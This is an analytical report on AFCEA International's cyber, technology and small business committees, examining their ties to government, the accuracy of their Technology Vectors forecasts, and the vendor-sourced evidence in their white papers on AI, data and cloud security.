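# AFCEA's technology, cyber and small business committees and their white papers on AI, data and cloud

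## Who sits on the committees and how they reach government

AFCEA International is a membership association for people who buy, sell, run and study communications, computing and cyber systems for defense and intelligence. Military and industry leaders founded it in 1946 as the Armed Forces Communications Association to keep the working ties they had formed during the Second World War, according to AFCEA's *Eighty Years of Connection, Innovation and Mission*. It added "Electronics" to its name in 1954 and set up an educational foundation in 1979. In GovEvents' *AFCEA International*, it describes itself as a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce rather than charities.

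In 2026 AFCEA had more than 30,000 individual members, more than 1,700 corporate members and about 140 chapters in over 30 countries. Companies pay it for membership, exhibit space and sponsorship, while government and military people attend its conferences free. In return, AFCEA's brochure *Empowering Innovation. Connecting Leaders. Advancing Global Security* promises companies "brand exposure to key government buyers and decision-makers". Small businesses make up 60% of the membership, according to AFCEA's *From the Desk of the Small Business Committee, January 2025* (2025).

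AFCEA's leaders come from the same mix of sellers and former buyers. Its board chair, Tamara Greenspan, was the Oracle senior vice president in charge of government defense and intelligence business when AFCEA (2025) announced another term for her. The executive committee that AFCEA (2024) announced a year earlier included people from SAIC, Boeing and Booz Allen Hamilton, all large federal contractors. Bruce Crawford, a retired lieutenant general, became president in June 2026, according to AFCEA's *Lt. Gen. Bruce T. Crawford, USA (Ret.)*. When AFCEA announced the change, it noted that Crawford and his predecessor, Susan Lawrence, had both been the Army's chief information officer. The president approves the committees' charters and helps choose their chairs.

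### The committees and their rules

AFCEA's board chair can appoint management committees, which help with events, publications and education. *Committees*, the association's own list, names five: cyber, homeland security, intelligence, small business and technology. Six governance committees, including audit and membership, handle the association's internal affairs.

The table compares three of the management committees. It draws on AFCEA's web pages for the Cyber Committee and the Technology Committee, AFCEA's *Small Business Committee*, and the charters of the Technology Committee (AFCEA, 2026) and the Small Business Committee (AFCEA, 2023).

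| | Cyber | Technology | Small Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Main advocate and resource on cyber matters | Outreach to technology communities; study of emerging technology | Outreach to small firms; partnerships with larger ones |
| Government employees | Liaisons only | Full members with a vote, usually as liaisons | Members, usually as liaisons, with no limit on numbers |
| Private members | AFCEA members with cyber expertise | People with relevant experience, elected or appointed | Employees of AFCEA corporate members, elected or appointed |
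| Private members' term | Three years | Three years, normally renewable once | Three years, renewable once |
| Meetings | First Tuesday of the month, two hours | Monthly | Second Thursday of the month, two hours, usually online |
| Applications | December 1 to January 15 | June to August (web page); spring (charter) | July and August |

The committees differ most in how they treat officials. Employees of federal, state and local agencies can take part in the Cyber Committee only as liaisons, although military reservists and government contractors can be ordinary members. The Small Business Committee admits serving officials, and its charter caps private members at 48 but sets no limit on public ones. Individual AFCEA membership is "highly desirable" for officials under the charter, but the web page lists it as a requirement.

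The committees also have different rules for private members. AFCEA selects Cyber Committee members for their personal qualifications, regardless of employer, and Technology Committee members also serve as individuals. A seat on the Small Business Committee depends on the employer, and members who change jobs keep their seats only if the new company is, or becomes, a corporate member of AFCEA. Under the Small Business Committee's charter, the ideal mix of private members is 80% from small businesses and 20% from everyone else.

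John Gilligan and Jeff Sorenson co-chair the Cyber Committee. Gilligan is chief executive of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and was previously chief information officer of both the Air Force and the Energy Department, according to DSA's *John Gilligan*. He became co-chair in April 2013, according to *Jill Singer and John Gilligan Selected as Co-Chairs of AFCEA Cyber Committee* (Bogan, 2013), and AFCEA still listed him in May 2026, far longer than the two or perhaps three years a Technology Committee chair gets. Sorenson is a retired Army lieutenant general whom AFCEA lists as a partner at the consultancy A.T. Kearney. An older AFCEA page shows an earlier pair who also moved from government to the private sector. Charles Croom ran the Defense Information Systems Agency before he joined Lockheed Martin, and Zal Azmi was the FBI's chief information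 officer before he joined the contractor CACI.

Richard Aldridge, whose employer AFCEA listed in 2024 as Dine Development, chairs the Technology Committee. The vice chair is Frank Konieczny of FK Innovation Consulting, who led the committee jointly with Anitha Raj of ARAR Technology when AFCEA published *From the Desk of the Technology Committee, November 2024* (2024). AFCEA introduces all three by their company titles, not government posts. It does the same for Tom Perry of VG Systems and Will Swann of Watershed Security, whom AFCEA's *From the Desk of the Small Business Committee, May 2025* (2025) named as leaders of the Small Business Committee. AFCEA's page for that committee listed no chairs in January 2026, and new terms start each October, so Perry and Swann may have since stepped down.

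Any of these names may be out of date, because AFCEA is slow to update its committee pages. Its main list still had a call for applications to the Membership Committee with a deadline of August 30, 2024. In April 2026, the Technology Committee's page still had text from an old charter, three months after a new one had replaced it. The newest entry in *Committee Corner*, AFCEA's column of committee news, is from August 2025, though the column is meant to be monthly.

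### Innovation without an innovation committee

AFCEA has no innovation committee among its management and governance committees. Its Small Business Committee has an Innovation Subcommittee, and its Cyber Committee wrote a proposal for a national innovation strategy in 2024. Most of AFCEA's other innovation work takes place on stage at events it calls Innovation Showcases.

The early showcases copied the television format in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors. AFCEA's *Cyber Technology Dives Into Innovation Showcase* describes a series that the Washington chapter ran for cyber companies. Each company had five minutes and two slides. Panels that included former White House, Defense Department and National Security Agency officials picked five finalists, and the audience at a cybersecurity conference chose the winner. The chapter tried to arrange meetings between the winner and the conference's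 keynote speakers. For a follow-up open only to small businesses that belonged to AFCEA, the organizers asked agencies which technologies they most wanted, so that companies would know what to pitch.

The number of government judges at AFCEA's pitch contests varied. AFCEA advertised its 2019 series as a chance to pitch to "government and nongovernment technology experts", but the four provisional judges named in TV Worldwide's *AFCEA Innovation Showcase Series* (2019) all worked in the private sector. One had retired as the Coast Guard's chief information security officer, and another was vice chair of AFCEA's Homeland Security Committee. By 2025, venture capitalists were judging a related contest at TechNet Emergence, a conference supported by the Defense Department, the nonprofit MITRE and the National Science Foundation. Six young companies had four minutes each to present, AFCEA (2025)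 reported. The antenna company Saltenna won. Andrew Parlock, whose company Space Phoenix came second, valued the chance to explain his plans to a government audience "that I just wouldn't otherwise get to".

AFCEA now uses the showcase name for several different things. *2025 TechNet Indo-Pacific Innovation Showcase* (AFCEA, 2025) is a compendium of company submissions, while the schedule for the WEST naval conference in February 2026 lists the showcase as one of the stages (AFCEA/USNI, 2026). For its April 2026 showcase, the Northern Virginia chapter allotted four companies 15 minutes each on stage to demonstrate a technology (AFCEA NOVA, 2026). A place in an "Innovation Showcase" might therefore mean that former officials chose a company over its competitors, or only that its submission appeared in a compendium.

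### How information reaches officials, and comes back

The most regular channel to government is the monthly meeting. Gilligan described it in AFCEA's *Understanding Today's Cyber Issues*, an interview from after the SolarWinds hack of 2020. A guest speaker, often from government, tells the Cyber Committee about something new, and members ask questions and react. At other meetings, the speaker comes from industry and presents a security technology. Gilligan said some officials come purely for the feedback. He guessed that half of the industry members had worked in government, often at a senior level, which would make them a useful audience for a policy still being developed.

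Small Business Committee meetings deal more directly with winning contracts. Brillient, a company whose chief executive once chaired the committee, described a session with Valerie Muck, then director of the Air Force's small business programs. Two small companies present at each monthly meeting. Members also hear about possible partners and upcoming procurements, and early notice of a procurement is much more useful to a small contractor than a white paper.

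Liaisons are a more formal channel, at least for the Defense Department. AFCEA's 2026 Technology Committee charter reproduces the department's ethics rule, which works like this:

1. The head of a Defense Department organization consults an ethics official and determines in writing that the department has a significant and continuing interest in being represented.
2. The head appoints the liaison by letter, and the organization evaluates that letter every year.
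3. The liaison presents the department's views to the committee, and makes clear that they bind nobody.
4. The liaison briefs the department's leadership on the committee's positions, where these bear directly on the department's interests.

Information therefore flows both ways, and through the fourth step the committee's opinions can reach senior officials even if nobody reads its papers. The rule also keeps liaisons out of an outside body's day-to-day management and control. AFCEA nonetheless gives its public-sector full members a vote on all Technology Committee matters, and the charter contains no explanation of how this vote fits with the rule.

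Committee rosters give some idea of which officials and company executives meet. The Technology Committee announced twelve new members in November 2024. Two worked for the Defense Department, one of them as a technical director at the National Security Agency. The others included a director from Amazon Web Services and the chief strategy officer of NTT DATA Services. AFCEA also listed Henry Holcombe, chief information officer of the Patent and Trademark Office, as a member of the committee.

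Members of the Cyber Committee write white papers, which AFCEA distributes to leaders in industry and government. The Technology Committee produces Technology Vectors, a slide briefing for officials. Occasionally the government asks for advice. Gilligan recalled that three or four years before the interview, a member of the White House National Security Council had asked for the Cyber Committee's thoughts on a national cyber strategy, and the committee had written recommendations in reply. He did not say what the White House did with them.

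The committee also used to hold an annual classified conference for at most 150 to 200 people from government and industry. Gilligan described it as an exchange rather than a series of briefings, and the committee usually wrote an unclassified paper afterwards. The last one before the interview dealt with AI in cyber attack and defense.

The best-documented case of committee members working on government problems is TechNet Augusta 2020, a conference on Army cyber and electronic warfare that moved online because of the pandemic. That May, the Army asked industry for help with some of its hardest problems. AFCEA's compendium (2020) contains sixteen problem statements, several of them about AI and data. The Army wanted software that could read a written operations order and pick out the tasks in it, and a machine learning system that could spot suspicious behavior in encrypted traffic without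 decrypting it. In another statement, it admitted that it could not access, share and interpret data well enough for its commanders to exploit AI and cloud computing.

Large suppliers such as SAP and Thales, as well as smaller firms, sent in more than 60 proposals. A few companies proposed much the same product for several problems. Experts from what AFCEA called its "Technical Committee", presumably the Technology Committee, reviewed the proposals. AFCEA then gave the compendium to Army leaders, program managers and technologists, and some of the companies presented their ideas at the event.

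The Army told industry what it needed, companies replied, and the committee's volunteers assessed the replies. This was an unusual position for the volunteers, who came from industry themselves and were judging what other companies hoped to sell. A good review did not bring a contract, but it gave a company the attention of people who run programs, and the Army got a collection of ideas to read. AFCEA has continued to use the format. In AFCEA's *TNA Solutions Showcase 2025* (2025), dozens of companies again answered problem statements from the Army's cyber center, and the companies with the top answers won time on a stage.

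### Papers among the advertisements

Readers who are not on AFCEA's distribution list can find the white papers in its Resource Library, alongside material from companies. One version of the library's front page, whose newest items dated from August 2025, listed twenty items. Thirteen came from companies, including Microsoft, Nokia and CrowdStrike, and seven came from AFCEA, only two of which were committee white papers. Anyone who wants to post there has to contact AFCEA's advertising department.

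Before opening a document, readers must fill in AFCEA's *Resource Request Form* with their name, title, organization and email address. AFCEA passes these details to the document's sponsor, so a reader who requests a company's paper becomes a sales lead. AFCEA is the provider of the committee papers, so those readers' details presumably stay with the association. Gilligan said that people could pick up a committee paper without having to "worry about somebody marketing them". That may well be true of the text, but the collection in which the paper appears is an advertising product.

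### The promise of an "unbiased" platform

The Technology Committee makes a stronger claim for itself. Under the charter that AFCEA (2023) adopted, it was to provide "an unbiased collaborative platform to investigate innovative technology solutions". The January 2026 charter has nearly the same sentence, with "explore" in place of "investigate". Much else changed between the two:

- The maximum size fell from 60 members to 40. The committee had about 60 when it took applications for fiscal year 2025, according to AFCEA's *Technology Committee Applications for FY25 Now Accepted*, so a third of the seats may have had to go.
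- Private members could once win re-election indefinitely. They can now serve a second term, and anything beyond that needs approval from the chair and AFCEA's own chief information officer.
- A passage on inclusion, diversity, equity and access disappeared. A sentence on valuing "a wide range of technical and operational backgrounds" took its place.
- The 2023 charter mentioned white papers among the jobs for short-term associate members. The 2026 charter does not mention white papers at all.
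- The older charter quoted a 1998 ethics rule, under which liaisons advised outside bodies on the Defense Department's interests. The passage in the new charter, from a 2024 version, adds the duty to brief the department's leaders.

Term limits and a smaller committee should bring in new people more often, and members may not represent their employers. But neither charter requires private members to disclose financial interests or to step aside when the committee discusses something their company sells, and neither provides for outside review of the committee's work. AFCEA's bylaws or general policies might cover some of this. Under the charters, the claim to be "unbiased" depends on the mix of members. A committee with Amazon Web Services and a dozen smaller vendors on it would probably notice if a paper favored one of them, but it has much less reason to object to a paper that urges the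 government to buy more technology from all of them.

Charters and rosters show who may join, who did, and which officials sat in the same meetings as which companies, but they are poor evidence of influence. Gilligan said of the Cyber Committee that "we are actually making a real difference", and he may be right, but he has co-chaired it since 2013. Checking his claim would require comparing the committee's recommendations to the National Security Council with the strategy the White House later wrote, or tracing one of the Augusta proposals to an Army contract.

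## Technology forecasts for senior officials: the Technology Vectors briefings

The Technology Committee uses its Technology Vectors slides to tell senior federal officials which new technologies matter and how to adopt them. It began the project around 2016, when Bob Childs was chairman. Volunteers formed a group for each technology. According to AFCEA's *Connecting the Dots Between Disruptive Technologies*, each group identified the key issues, broke them into subtopics and estimated what was likely to happen. The groups hoped to have conclusive forecasts by late 2017 that agencies could use to decide what to buy and when.

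AFCEA (2020) released an edition in the summer of 2020, and another followed in 2021. AFCEA (2022) offered an update to anyone who filled in its request form. No later edition appears to be public, although AFCEA still calls the briefing annual on the committee's web page.

The 2021 edition runs to more than 100 slides. AFCEA promoted it that August with a free webinar, *Connecting the Technology Dots*, for the armed services, intelligence agencies and other federal agencies. Much of the edition's advice is out of date, but enough time has passed to check its forecasts.

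### Eight topics and their authors

The table lists the leads and main forecasts in AFCEA's *Technology Vectors* (2021). Al Mink, who led the cloud group in 2016, shares credit for the cloud slides with Bryan Ward.

| Topic | Lead and employer | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | Vicki Barbur, KeyLogic Systems | 3D-printed modular units make up 30% of new construction by the mid-2020s |
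| Cloud computing | Bryan Ward, Unisys | 30% adoption by about 2018 |
| Big data and analytics | Shaun Bierweiler, Cloudera | None |
| Cybersecurity | Gil Duvall, Data Security Strategies | 30% adoption of advanced measures by about 2023 |
| Quantum computing | Rene Copeland, D-Wave | An adoption curve with no written date |
| Mobile and wireless | Anitha Raj, ARAR Technology | 50% adoption by about 2023 |
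| Artificial intelligence | William Halal, TechCast | 30% adoption by about 2027 |
| Blockchain | Nikhil Shenoy, Colvin Run Networks | Most world trade uses blockchain by 2030, a prediction from an opinion article |

Most topics have a slide with the same four boxes: why the technology matters, how it would help an agency's mission, how to adopt it and what could go wrong, and where to read more. Slides on subtopics follow, and most topics also have an adoption curve. The text is terse. On the first manufacturing slide, the only adoption advice is "Find suppliers who work at the leading edge of manufacturing."

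### How TechCast makes a forecast

Most of the forecasts came from TechCast, which Halal launched at George Washington University in 1998. Halal (2016), in *IT, Digital Economy, and Global Change*, described the process:

1. Nine editors search publications, interviews and conferences for information about a technology.
2. They compile figures on its adoption and market size, other people's forecasts, and trends for and against it.
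3. A panel of about 130 experts uses this background to enter estimates and comments.
4. TechCast pools the estimates and keeps updating the result.

For Technology Vectors, TechCast also fitted S-curves to published figures. The briefing contains no formula, but a standard S-curve is the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here A(t) is adoption in year t, K is the level at which it saturates, r sets the speed of growth, and m is the year when adoption reaches half of K. TechCast compares the best-fitting curve with the experts' estimates and, when they differ, usually chooses a forecast between the two.

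The cybersecurity curve had only two data points, but a curve with three unknowns needs at least three. The committee acknowledged that this curve "relies largely on the TechCast forecasts", yet it found the close agreement between the curve and the experts "assuring". If the experts' forecasts helped to shape the curve, the agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

Saturation is also hard to estimate early, because a logistic curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth while adoption is low, and curves with very different ceilings fit the same data. This is probably why the AI estimates were so far apart. The curve leveled off at a market of about $500 billion, while the experts expected $1,055 billion. The briefing's best estimate was about $700 billion.

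The two figures have an arithmetic mean of $777.5 billion and a geometric mean (the square root of their product) of about $726 billion. The chosen figure of $700 billion is below both means and puts about 64% of the weight on the curve. A geometric mean suits estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two, and here it rounds to $700 billion. But the committee stated no rule beyond "triangulating" between the sources, and Halal had already published a figure of about $700 billion in 2016, so the committee may have reused it.

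The date for AI is easier to reconstruct. Halal's 2016 slides put the AI market at $1 billion in 1993 and $36 billion by 2015. A logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of $700 billion reaches 30% of the ceiling in about 2027, the briefing's date. A ceiling of $500 billion moves the date to 2025, and one of $1,055 billion moves it to 2030. TechCast may have done the calculation differently, but uncertainty about the market's eventual size is enough to explain nearly all of its margin of plus or minus three years.

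The briefing also forecasts that "weak AI", which automates routine tasks, will enter the mainstream in about 2025, and that general AI, which can emulate the full range of human thought, will arrive in about 2040. Halal had given the same two dates in 2016, before five years of rapid progress in deep learning, with a margin of six years on the first. In 2016 he also cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the power of the brain by 2020, but the 2021 edition moved that date to about 2025.

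### Reasons to trust or doubt the method

In KMWorld's *The Future of the Future*, TechCast reported that several technologies had arrived within roughly three years of the date it forecast. It did not say how many or list the misses. It also said that its forecasts varied by about three years on average, but this measures consistency rather than accuracy.

TechCast argued that individual experts' biases cancel out when it pools their answers. That works if some experts are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but people who volunteer to forecast technological breakthroughs may well err in the same direction. *ForeST*, a summary of a forecasting program at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, says that pooling cancels individual bias but also averages out the better-informed opinions. IARPA rated prediction markets more accurate because they give more influence to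 people who forecast well.

The 2021 briefing lists a citation by the US National Academies among TechCast's credentials. The National Academies' *Evaluating Existing Persistent Forecasting Systems* gave TechCast a mixed assessment. The reviewers liked its simplicity, its constant updating and its mix of contributors, about half of whom were foreign. But TechCast did not disclose how it screened and analyzed topics, its criteria for choosing experts were unclear, and the reviewers could see no process for reducing bias. TechCast partially met five of the reviewers' six criteria and did worse on the sixth, its tools for processing data. Neither of the two other systems they examined met all six.

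A review of 310 past technology forecasts found that quantitative methods were more accurate than other methods, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). This finding gives some support to TechCast's curves where it had plenty of data, but little to a curve drawn through two points.

### How the forecasts turned out

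The construction forecast was the clearest miss. The Modular Building Institute, the industry's trade association, puts modular buildings at less than a tenth of new construction in North America, and 3D-printed buildings can only be a small part of that. The forecast also mixed two measures, with a baseline of 10% of *manufacturing* and a target of 30% of *construction*. The same slide describes the Chinese company Broad Group building the world's tallest skyscraper in 90 days. Broad announced such a tower but never built it.

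The cloud forecast was already out of date when AFCEA published it. In a 2021 briefing, the committee wrote that an estimate of 30% adoption "by 2018 or so seems reliable", without checking whether it had come true. The committee was also reassured that the curve's ceiling of about $450 billion was close to the experts' figure of $481 billion. In November 2024 the research company Gartner forecast that spending on public cloud services would reach $723 billion in 2025, about a fifth more than in 2024. Definitions of the market vary, but it does not appear to have levelled off below $500 billion, so both figures were probably far too low.

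The AI forecast of 30% adoption by 2027 looks better, at least if "adoption" means the share of businesses that use AI at all. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. If adoption means the share of workers, the forecast either came true early or has some way to go, depending on how often someone must use AI to count. Adoption could also mean 30% of the saturated market, or annual sales of about $210 billion. The committee did not specify which it meant.

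It is too early to judge the general AI forecast. Halal's view that creative tasks were "not likely to be automated soon" looks wrong, since AI systems now write software and prove new theorems.

Other forecasts are too vague to score. "Advanced cyber security" covered zero trust, lightweight encryption, defenses against ransomware, and tools for verifying suppliers and detecting counterfeits. It is unclear whether an organization that had one of these in 2023 would count as an adopter. The mobile forecast is also unclear about who would adopt what. Its curve reached 50% adoption in 2019, the experts expected a later date, and the briefing settled on 2023. The cybersecurity slides also gave a roughly 30% chance of a devastating attack "over the next few years" without defining "devastating" or setting an end date.

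TechCast could make forecasts precise enough for anyone to check. In 2016 Halal forecast that half the world would be online by 2019, plus or minus two years, and the world passed that mark in 2018 or 2019. The forecast was fairly easy because the figure was already close to half.

*Experts Identify Emerging Technologies*, an AFCEA article about one edition, left out some of the caution in the forecasts. It repeated the construction forecast and reported that experts agreed that stronger cybersecurity tools "will reach the 30 percent adoption level by about 2023", but it did not mention how few data points there were.

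### What the committee advised on cloud, data and AI

The cloud slides are more useful than the cloud forecast. They start with the definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US technical standards. Under this definition, cloud computing gives users on-demand network access to a shared pool of resources, such as servers and storage, that they can obtain or release quickly and with little effort. An agency can rent basic computing infrastructure, a platform for building software, or finished applications.

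The committee then explained the Defense Department's impact levels, which determine what kind of cloud may hold which data. They extend FedRAMP, the federal government's general program for approving cloud services:

- **Level 2** is for public, unclassified data, on shared or dedicated infrastructure.
- **Level 4** is for sensitive unclassified data. The provider may use shared infrastructure if it has strong evidence of virtual separation and monitoring.
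- **Level 5** is for more sensitive unclassified data, including national security systems, and requires dedicated infrastructure.
- **Level 6** is for classified data such as secret material, on dedicated infrastructure approved for classified information.

The slide on what to move to the cloud first is the most practical one for a manager with hundreds of old systems. As "low-hanging fruit", the committee recommended finished cloud applications for common office functions such as email, rented platforms for developing and testing software, and rented infrastructure for applications unique to the agency.

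According to the same slide, cost savings were often not the most important factor in agencies' decisions to migrate. Security and other constraints particular to government also mattered. This usefully qualifies the usual sales pitch and the committee's own list of cloud benefits, which puts cost savings first. The finding probably comes from a decision framework by Mink listed in the references, but the slides do not give the number of migrations or agencies behind it.

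Mink had raised harder problems in 2016. Agencies struggled to get data out of their old systems, feared dependence on a single provider, and faced serious consequences if sensitive data ended up in the wrong cloud. He was enthusiastic about containers, which package an application with the software it needs so it can move between clouds. The 2021 edition includes containers in its best practices but leaves dependence on one provider out of its list of challenges.

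The omission was odd because the slides link to a notice for JEDI, the Defense Department's plan to award a single company a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The department canceled JEDI in July 2021, seven weeks before AFCEA's webinar. In December 2022, the department awarded JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The committee had described the briefing as a "living" document that it would update frequently.

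On data, the committee recommended open-source software and open architectures, along with commercial tools and help from "enterprise providers". It warned that many big data projects had produced data lakes, large stores of raw data, without meaningfully connecting their contents. It proposed graph databases, which store the relationships between items as well as the items themselves, so that an analyst could follow links between, say, people, companies and payments without matching up separate tables each time. The committee claimed in its slides that performance "remains constant with data growth", but cited no test or source. The slides also contain little about how to decide who owns an agency's data, who may see it and whether it is correct.

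In its brief advice on AI, the committee said agencies should start with simple tasks before moving to more complex and important ones, combine AI with human judgment, involve employees and other affected groups in the design, and train staff to take control when a system fails. It also recommended backup AI systems, although a backup built on similar data could fail in the same way as the original. It cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that involving employees and other affected groups would beat traditional approaches by roughly 100%, but didn't explain what McKinsey had measured.

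### Vendors as authors

Bierweiler, who led the data topic, worked for Cloudera, which sells data software. Five of the nine links on the main data slide go to vendors, including one to Cloudera's product page. Another goes to Hortonworks, which had merged with Cloudera in 2019. The data lead in 2016, Victoria Huttar, was the Hortonworks account executive for the Defense Department. She singled out Hadoop and NiFi, two open-source programs central to her employer's business, and warned that "you can't wait another 10 years" to decide how to manage data.

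Quantum computing is a subtler case. Copeland worked for D-Wave, known for its quantum annealers, which are designed for optimization problems. IBM, Google and others were building universal machines, which run sequences of quantum logic operations. Copeland's slides describe annealers as "ideal" for certain problems and resilient to noise, but include a warning about the heavy overhead of correcting errors in universal machines. Both points have a technical basis. Copeland also stated plainly that D-Wave's machines could not run Shor's algorithm, the method for breaking common forms of encryption, and the reading list includes links to D-Wave's competitors. But the list of applications starts with two of D-Wave's own conferences, and the slides suggest, without evidence, that quantum computers could cut some medical computing from weeks to seconds.

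The slides were out of date on quantum annealers, even with a vendor's employee involved. They put the machines at 2,048 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, although D-Wave had launched one with more than 5,000 in 2020.

Halal was in a similar position, since he wrote the AI topic and had founded the company whose AI forecast it endorsed. Two links in that topic, to IBM Watson and Accenture, are click-through addresses from Google advertisements. Their inclusion was probably careless, but it is hard to reconcile with the charter's promise of an "unbiased" platform.

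There is still a good case for using people from industry. They know which obstacles hold up a project after the briefing, and they raised several points that an academic with no product to sell might have missed. Raj's mobile group reported that Defense Department security approvals were too slow and too expensive, and that few of the department's organizations had adopted enterprise Wi-Fi. Barbur covered the certification of 3D-printed aircraft parts and the risk of counterfeits. Duvall asked what return agencies would get from zero trust, a question that is awkward for companies selling it. Shenoy's company worked on blockchain, yet the blockchain slides include a government guide to deciding whether an agency needs a blockchain.

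AFCEA also printed each lead's employer near the front of the briefing, so officials could take it into account. Officials would have found it harder to spot what a lead left out. A second author from a competing company could have helped with that, and the committee has since had suitable candidates. The new members that AFCEA (2023) announced two years later included an employee of Quantinuum, which builds universal quantum computers. Gurdip Singh of George Mason University was also available to give a professor's view.

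## Papers that compile policy and cases: AI, data and cloud in cybersecurity

The Cyber Committee makes fewer predictions than the Technology Committee. In its papers on cloud, data and AI, it mostly collects policies, expert opinions and companies' success stories, and adds advice.

Jill Singer, who became the committee's co-chair in 2013, wrote two of its earlier papers with Jamie Dos Santos. According to AFCEA's *Cyber Committee Shares Expertise*, one covers when cloud computing is a good way to handle big data. For the other, on cloud security, they collected views from more than two dozen cyber leaders in companies, government and universities. They concluded that organizations needed to develop staff who understood both cloud computing and security.

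In 2018 the committee turned to big data analytics, which means searching very large collections of data for patterns. A security analyst might use it to find one intruder's traces in the logs of thousands of machines. AFCEA's *Big Data Can Lead to Big Problems* (2018) summarizes the recommendations:

- The government should use these tools to protect its own networks and critical infrastructure, and should speed up research on them.
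- Researchers should do more work like IBM's, which applied AI to the data that security monitoring systems collect. Joint research by companies such as GE and C3 IoT also deserved attention.
- Government research organizations should work together on these technologies if possible, and let industry help shape and conduct the research.
- Organizations should encrypt data in transit, in storage and, if possible, during processing.
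- Intelligence agencies should study other countries' policies and doctrines for exploiting big data.

The encryption advice was specific enough for an agency to act on. The committee pointed to the breach at the Office of Personnel Management, where one intruder moved easily between systems. But Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, told Congress in 2015 that encryption would not have helped there, because the attackers had valid credentials. The research advice was more self-serving, since a committee with many industry members asked for industry to have a say in public research.

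### The 2024 paper on AI

*Navigating the Future of Cybersecurity with Artificial Intelligence* (Farrell, DeMeo and colleagues, 2024), the committee's main paper on AI, is much longer. It explains how AI could help defend networks and advises four groups of leaders. The paper lists nine people, including Rhonda Farrell, Ray DeMeo, Marcus Sachs and Samuel Visner. AFCEA printed no employers beside the names, as it had in Technology Vectors, so readers cannot easily check for conflicts of interest.

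The paper has 49 pages, about 20 of them appendices. A seven-page glossary defines terms, such as "capsule networks", that appear nowhere else in the paper.

They compare AI adoption by region, describing Europe as putting regulation and ethics first, which can slow adoption, and Asia-Pacific countries as adopting AI quickly, sometimes before making rules for it. They describe the Americas as balancing innovation with national security, although the United States is the only country they discuss there. They give no figures for adoption, spending or results in any region, so an official could not use the comparison to judge whether strict rules had made European networks safer or less safe.

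The table summarizes their recommendations.

| Audience | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Defense and military leaders | Invest in autonomous systems, drones and AI for surveillance; adopt zero trust; work with the AI industry; appoint chief AI officers |
| Civilian agencies | Appoint chief AI officers and assess risks regularly; use AI to detect and respond to attacks; share good practice with companies and universities |
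| People who protect infrastructure | Automate threat detection and defenses; predict supply and maintenance problems; monitor sites with AI; help develop standards |
| Policymakers | Pass laws on AI standards and testing; widen researchers' access to computing power and data; carry out federal AI policy; cooperate internationally |

Most of these recommendations are sensible, but none comes with a cost, a deadline or an order of priority. Some were also late. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued memo M-24-10, which gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer. In October, Farrell and colleagues recommended that civilian agencies appoint one, although their paper describes the OMB requirement.

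### How AI can adjust access checks

The paper is more useful on how AI could support zero trust, a security design in which no user or device gets access just because it is already inside the network. Every request has to pass a check. Farrell and colleagues describe how software could vary the strictness of that check:

1. The software learns how each person normally works, including the usual devices, locations and login times.
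2. When the person requests access, it compares the request with this baseline and estimates the risk. It also takes account of the person's role and the sensitivity of the data.
3. An employee on a known device in a usual place goes through standard multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a code. An unfamiliar device or location triggers extra checks.
4. The software keeps watching after login. An unusual transfer of data can set off an alert, end the session or remove the person's access.

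This could catch an intruder with a stolen password, which a one-time check at login would miss. Darktrace's *ARTEX Shows Why Behavioral Security Matters in the AI Era* (2026) describes a recent example from a customer's cloud. An intruder used a stolen identity to list keys and secrets across many services, then changed security rules and ran scripts. An administrator might do any one of these things, so only the combination looked like an attack. Darktrace sells software that looks for such combinations, which gave it a commercial reason to pick this case.

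The hard part is deciding how unusual a request must be before the software acts. A threshold that is too low locks out employees who are traveling or have changed jobs, and one that is too high lets intruders through. Farrell and colleagues do not discuss this choice or give error rates. They also do not address intruders who are already active while the software is learning what is normal, or who change their behavior slowly enough to shift the baseline.

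### Cases from the companies that sell the tools

Farrell and colleagues report no data of their own. Their evidence that AI works is an appendix of eleven cases, eight of them about companies. Every case is a success, and they conclude that AI's capabilities "have proven to be more effective than traditional methods". They also cite the same set of company cases in the notes to their explanation of zero trust.

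The Darktrace case is the best documented. *Lost in Translation* (Ramanathan, 2024), a post on Darktrace's own blog, describes 55 phishing emails sent to a customer over three days in March 2024. They came from the real domain of a fast-food chain's Chinese division and passed a standard check on the sender. Each had a Word document with a QR code that led to a malicious site registered the same day. Darktrace's software held the emails back because the sender was new, the login came from Singapore rather than China, and nobody on the network had visited the site before.

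AFCEA's version follows this account closely and links to the post, but it repeats whole passages without quotation marks, including a closing sentence about how the product protected the customer from "potential financial and reputation damage". It leaves out the number of emails. Neither version gives the number of legitimate emails the software held back or the number of attacks it missed, both of which a buyer would need.

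AFCEA's account of NVIDIA's Morpheus, a set of tools for building security software, is less faithful to its source. Farrell and colleagues write that Morpheus detected and stopped a spear phishing campaign (emails written to deceive a particular person) against a financial institution. The post they cite, which NVIDIA published in March 2023, reports no such attack. It mentions financial institutions only to say that they face different emails than healthcare organizations do. The spear phishing feature was not yet available, and NVIDIA promised it for "a future release".

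The customer in that post was the retailer Best Buy, which reported 96% accuracy in detecting phishing emails and a false positive rate under 20%. NVIDIA did not define either figure. If the software caught 96% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 20% of legitimate ones, then among 10,000 emails, 100 of them phishing, it would catch 96 and raise 1,980 false alarms, about 21 for every phishing email caught. The actual false positive rate may have been well below 20%, but a detection rate alone is a poor guide to a tool's value.

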